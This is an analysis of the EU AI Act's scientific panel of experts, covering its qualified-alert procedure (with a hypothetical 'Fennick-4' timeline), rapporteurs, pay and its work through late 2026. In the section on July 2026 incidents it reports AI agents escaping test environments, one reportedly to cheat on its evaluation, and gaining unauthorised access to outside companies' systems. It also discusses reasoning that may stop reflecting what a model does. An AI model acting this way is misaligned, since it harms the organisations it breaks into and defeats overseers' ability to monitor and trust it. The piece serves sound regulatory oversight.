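| 17 May | The panel sends the results of a second set of experiments | Decision due by 31 May |
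| 28 May | The AI Office informs the Board, and the Commission asks Fennick for its user numbers and other details | First measure after the alert |
| 14 June | The Commission designates Fennick-4 as a model with systemic risk | Fennick can seek reassessment after six months |

Almost 17 weeks pass between the model's release and the first measure in response to the alert, even though nobody in this example misses a deadline. The AI Office could consult the Board and begin an evaluation after the designation in June, but Fennick might have released a newer model by then.

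The panel could have acted much faster by voting on 22 February on an alert based on the members' own experiments. If the AI Office had accepted that alert as complete, it would have had to decide by 8 March. The Commission could then have demanded the test reports itself, without 20 votes from the panel. If the danger is urgent, members should probably send the alert first and leave the documents until later. But some members might not vote for an alert with less evidence, and the AI Office could close it more easily.

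### Who appoints rapporteurs and who gets paid

The example assumes that the Commission agreed to appoint a rapporteur for an alert that members had started themselves. Under Article 7, the Commission "may" appoint one for any of the panel's tasks, but it is not required to. Without a rapporteur, the members could still gather public evidence and seek 31 votes, but they could not request Fennick's documents.

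The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Under Article 7, the Commission does so in consultation with the chair, whereas Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and Recital 6 to one appointed by the chair and secretariat together. The secretariat consists of Commission staff, so in every version the members need the Commission's cooperation. This makes some sense, since somebody has to check for conflicts of interest and make sure that the same few experts don't get all the work. But it also allows the Commission to block a request for documents before the AI Office has to give any reasons for refusing it.

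The rapporteur in the example would not be entitled to a fee under Article 9 by being appointed, because the AI Office had not requested the task. The three members who advise the Commission after 28 May would have a better claim to a fee, because they would be helping the AI Office with its own measures. The Commission reimburses travel costs in either case, within its budget.

Recital 7 explains why experts should receive adequate pay for requested tasks, but not why work on their own initiative should be unpaid. Presumably the Commission doesn't want members to create paid work for themselves. The guide to the panel on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions paid rapporteurs and contributors but doesn't discuss this exception.

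The exception could influence which alerts the panel prepares. A professor with a full teaching load may have no time to write an unpaid alert, while an organisation that tests models might let its staff write one during working hours. Those staff may well be the best people to write alerts, but the panel would then depend on their employers' priorities. The AI Office could avoid this by asking for further work as soon as members show it credible early evidence, which would allow the Commission to pay them.

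### Evaluations, hearings and help for national authorities

Under its 2026 regulation, the European Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, but it must normally choose other experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu.

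Evaluators face closer checks than ordinary panel members. The Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. It must also assess whether their information security is suitable. A member who recently did paid testing for a developer might therefore be free to vote on an alert but a poor choice to evaluate a model. The provider can object to an evaluator, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the person does not meet the criteria.

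The panel can also collect evidence through hearings, both for alerts and for its other work, without needing a rapporteur. If at least three members request a hearing with interested parties, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one or decline. The regulation does not oblige a provider to attend. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. In the Fennick case, a hearing might help members learn how hospitals protect their networks, but they could hardly use it to discuss an attack that still worked.

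According to the European Commission's *Recital 151*, the panel helps national authorities in order to strengthen their capacity to enforce the Act. If the AI Office approves a market surveillance authority's request under Article 14, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. Panel members who start an alert are not guaranteed as much help. The rapporteur could then use the panel's procedure to request documents about the model used in a product. Only the rapporteur and contributors would get access through that procedure, so the national authority would receive their advice but not the documents.

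### The rules of procedure

Article 8 requires the panel to adopt rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, and Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish them "without undue delay". The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations of confidentiality and commitment but does not mention rules of procedure. Five months after the appointments, either the panel had not adopted the rules or the secretariat had not made them easy to find.

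Outsiders therefore cannot tell how a member puts an alert to a vote, how long other members have to respond, or what a rapporteur may tell them about confidential documents. The rules can add detail to the alert procedure but cannot lower the majority that the Implementing Regulation requires.

The rules must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, the 17 members who did not vote in the Fennick example would have counted in favour. It is unclear whether silence would satisfy the requirement that a majority of members decide. The secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them, so the panel could not adopt the procedure for alerts without the Commission's consent.

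## What the panel has done since June 2026

By early December 2026 the panel had met three times and had helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments. The Commission's pages on the panel showed no opinion, recommendation or qualified alert.

### A late start

The Commission presented the new panel to the AI Board in June, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. The Commission's list of Board meetings gives the meeting date as 11 June, ten days after the appointments.

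The panel's first regular meeting is hard to date because the European Commission's page on the panel does not mention it. It must have taken place online, because the Commission described the 23 November meeting as the panel's second regular meeting and its first in person.

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose models until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months, so it could not send alerts for most of that time. The first serious test of the system came in the last two weeks of the period.

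### The incidents of July 2026

In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reported that the agent did so to cheat on its evaluation, and called it the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

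Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a news report that Euronext carried. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The panel was less than two months old, and there is no public sign that it considered an alert. An alert would have given the AI Office little new information, since the companies had already reported what happened. The experts could have been more useful in judging whether similar escapes were likely at other laboratories. That question is harder, and a provider has little reason to answer it for its competitors.

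### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it announced a tool for complaints about AI systems, another for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

In the same announcement, the European Commission named Professor Abate, who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, to a scientific role supporting the AI Office's testing and evaluation of models. This appears to be Alessandro Abate, who was still on the panel's list of members on 5 November. If so, one of the sixty experts who advise the Office also helps to run its scientific work. The ban in Article 10(2) of the Implementing Regulation concerns ties to providers, so it does not cover this. But the Act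 also bars members from taking instructions from anyone, and someone supporting the Office's work would probably have to take instructions from it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia and concerned safety, security and training methods. Many of the questions were about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

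Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. That is probably a smaller group than the 30 or more companies, some of which may have received only the copyright questions.

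These requests came soon after the summer's incidents, but they were general questions to the whole industry. The Commission does not say the panel was involved in them.

### The special meeting of 9 October

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting, which Virkkunen opened. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement.

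Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and use other software to search it for signs of trouble. If the written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, a developer might not notice an escape attempt until the model has left its test environment. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which could then do more of the work on the next generation. If this sped up releases, the AI Office would have less time to act on an alert about any one model.

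The meeting took place about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is slow for an emergency, but it led to the panel's first known contribution to enforcement.

### The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

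The panel's questions were probably part of a further round of requests. The European Commission states that, after the meeting of 9 October, the panel contributed questions to requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information.

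The Commission asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, the technical barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. It also asked whether any breach had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

The first of these questions is the most valuable because the public knew only about the incidents that the companies had chosen to disclose. A full count would show whether those were rare accidents or part of a pattern. It would also include breaches that did no damage. Companies have little reason to publicise these, but they may be better evidence of how often the barriers fail.

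According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed the same issue on 9 October, so the question may well have come from its members, although the Commission hasn't said who wrote which questions.

The Implementing Regulation gives panel members no right to read the answers, because the AI Office made the requests itself. The Office may still share some of the answers. If it doesn't, the experts will have helped frame the inquiry but won't be able to assess the replies for the Office.

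### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

Both incidents happened during tests, so the AI Act may not cover them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the laboratories' testing outside the AI Office's authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in September the New York Times described the Hugging Face break-in as legally unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

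The Commission maintains that its rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Virkkunen said so on the day of the panel's special meeting, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In line with this position, the AI Office has demanded information about the incidents.

The text of the Act partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", release or use. Providers must also report a top-end model while they are still building it, as the European Commission reminded them before enforcement began. These duties suggest that the Act applies to models before their release.

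The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well, even though an agent that breaks into a working company's network has plainly reached the real world.

The lawyers' argument depends heavily on which models were involved, because the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time, the argument is much weaker for that model than for an unreleased prototype.

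The Commission probably also has a good case for asking how a provider's general security measures work, since the same measures protect its released models. Its case would be weakest if it tried to fine a company for something a prototype did. Settling that would take a formal decision and probably a ruling from the EU's courts.

The outcome also matters to the panel because it can issue a qualified alert only about a general-purpose AI model, a term that does not cover research prototypes. Members who learned of a dangerous unreleased model might have to present their alert as a warning about a related model already on the market, or write to the AI Office informally. The experts on loss of control are likely to worry most about new and unreleased models, because these are often the most capable and the least tested.

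### The November meetings

On 16 November Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, the panel's chair and vice-chair, explained the panel's work to the Advisory Forum. Jean Carberry, who chairs the AI Board, explained the Board's work. Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Laura Lázaro Cabrera, one of the Forum's co-chairs, addressed the Board. The European Commission says the aim was to explore "synergies" between the three bodies.

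The panel's work may overlap with the Forum's. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked Forum members to discuss AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. The panel was already dealing with agents because of the summer's incidents. A sensible division would be for the panel to handle the technical question of how agents escape, and for the Forum to advise on what businesses and consumers need to know about the agents they use.

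The panel held its second regular meeting in Brussels and online on 23 November. In the morning, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it needs scientific advice. It also invited them to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations of models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
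- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Apart from evaluations, the list closely follows the systemic risks that the Commission named when enforcement began. Fortune (2026) reported that these also included threats to fundamental rights, which the panel might cover under socio-technical risks. The list omits the measurement of training compute, although the Commission had made it one of the eight areas of expertise in its call for members. That may be reasonable for a first round of projects, but training compute largely determines which providers have to follow the strictest rules.

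After almost six months, the panel was still deciding on the scope of its projects. Members have other jobs, and the incidents took up part of the autumn. Still, a third of the way through their two-year terms, they will probably have only begun the studies that the AI Office wants.

### Criticism of the pace of enforcement

Critics have mostly focused on the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, and the New York Times put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Pisonero Hernández says 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the European think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the present number.

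Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission's working methods are too slow for such fast-moving events and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report. Voss made these criticisms even though he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

In November, an open letter asked the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments, to ensure full enforcement. Pour Demain wrote it with The Future Society and CeSIA. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk, the letter calls on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also argues that the strictest duties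 depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about matters such as compute and test results.

The second demand is stronger. A formal request obliges a company to answer correctly, but someone still has to notice when an answer is wrong, and the panel has members who could do so.

The letter also puts the panel in a slightly awkward position, because Moës heads The Future Society. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the rules on providers don't forbid a member's organisation from campaigning for strict enforcement. But a company facing a fine might cite the letter as evidence that the panel's vice-chair had already taken sides. The Commission would be wise to keep Moës away from tasks that concern particular providers, at least while the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic continue.

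The Commission has replied that the Act is strong enough. It argues that the law forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

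Before enforcement began, the European Commission also defended a gentler approach, calling technical dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and pointing out that it had held them since 2025. This is a fair answer to the charge that it had done nothing before August, and both companies did report their incidents early. But the dialogues do not resolve the complaint about staff. A unit that can examine only a few models at a time can make only limited use of strong powers, and outside experts with other jobs can fill only part of the shortage.

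### What the panel must publish

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with protection for confidential business information. The 5 November version of the European Commission's page on the panel contains none, and the Commission's notice of the 23 November meeting mentions none.

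This is not necessarily a breach, because the panel's known work consists of discussions and suggested questions, and neither is clearly an opinion or a recommendation. The Commission did disclose that the panel had contributed questions, and it summarised what the companies had to answer. Publishing the full questions could have helped the companies' competitors, or shown attackers where the AI Office suspected a weakness.

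But the panel could publish very little for a long time and still stay within the rules. If it gives most of its advice by commenting in meetings or adding to the AI Office's own documents, the duty in Article 12 will seldom apply. When the duty does apply, almost any serious opinion on a particular model will draw on test results or security details that the provider considers confidential. The secretariat could often publish a version with those details removed, as competition authorities do with their decisions. The panel's planned work on evaluation methods should be easier to publish, since a good test is useful to every provider and need not reveal anything about one company's model.

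The duty to publish opinions and recommendations probably does not cover qualified alerts, which are a separate instrument. The panel may therefore have sent an alert even though none is public. For example, it could have voted for one in the autumn, and the AI Office could have closed it within two weeks, without anyone outside the Commission and the panel knowing.
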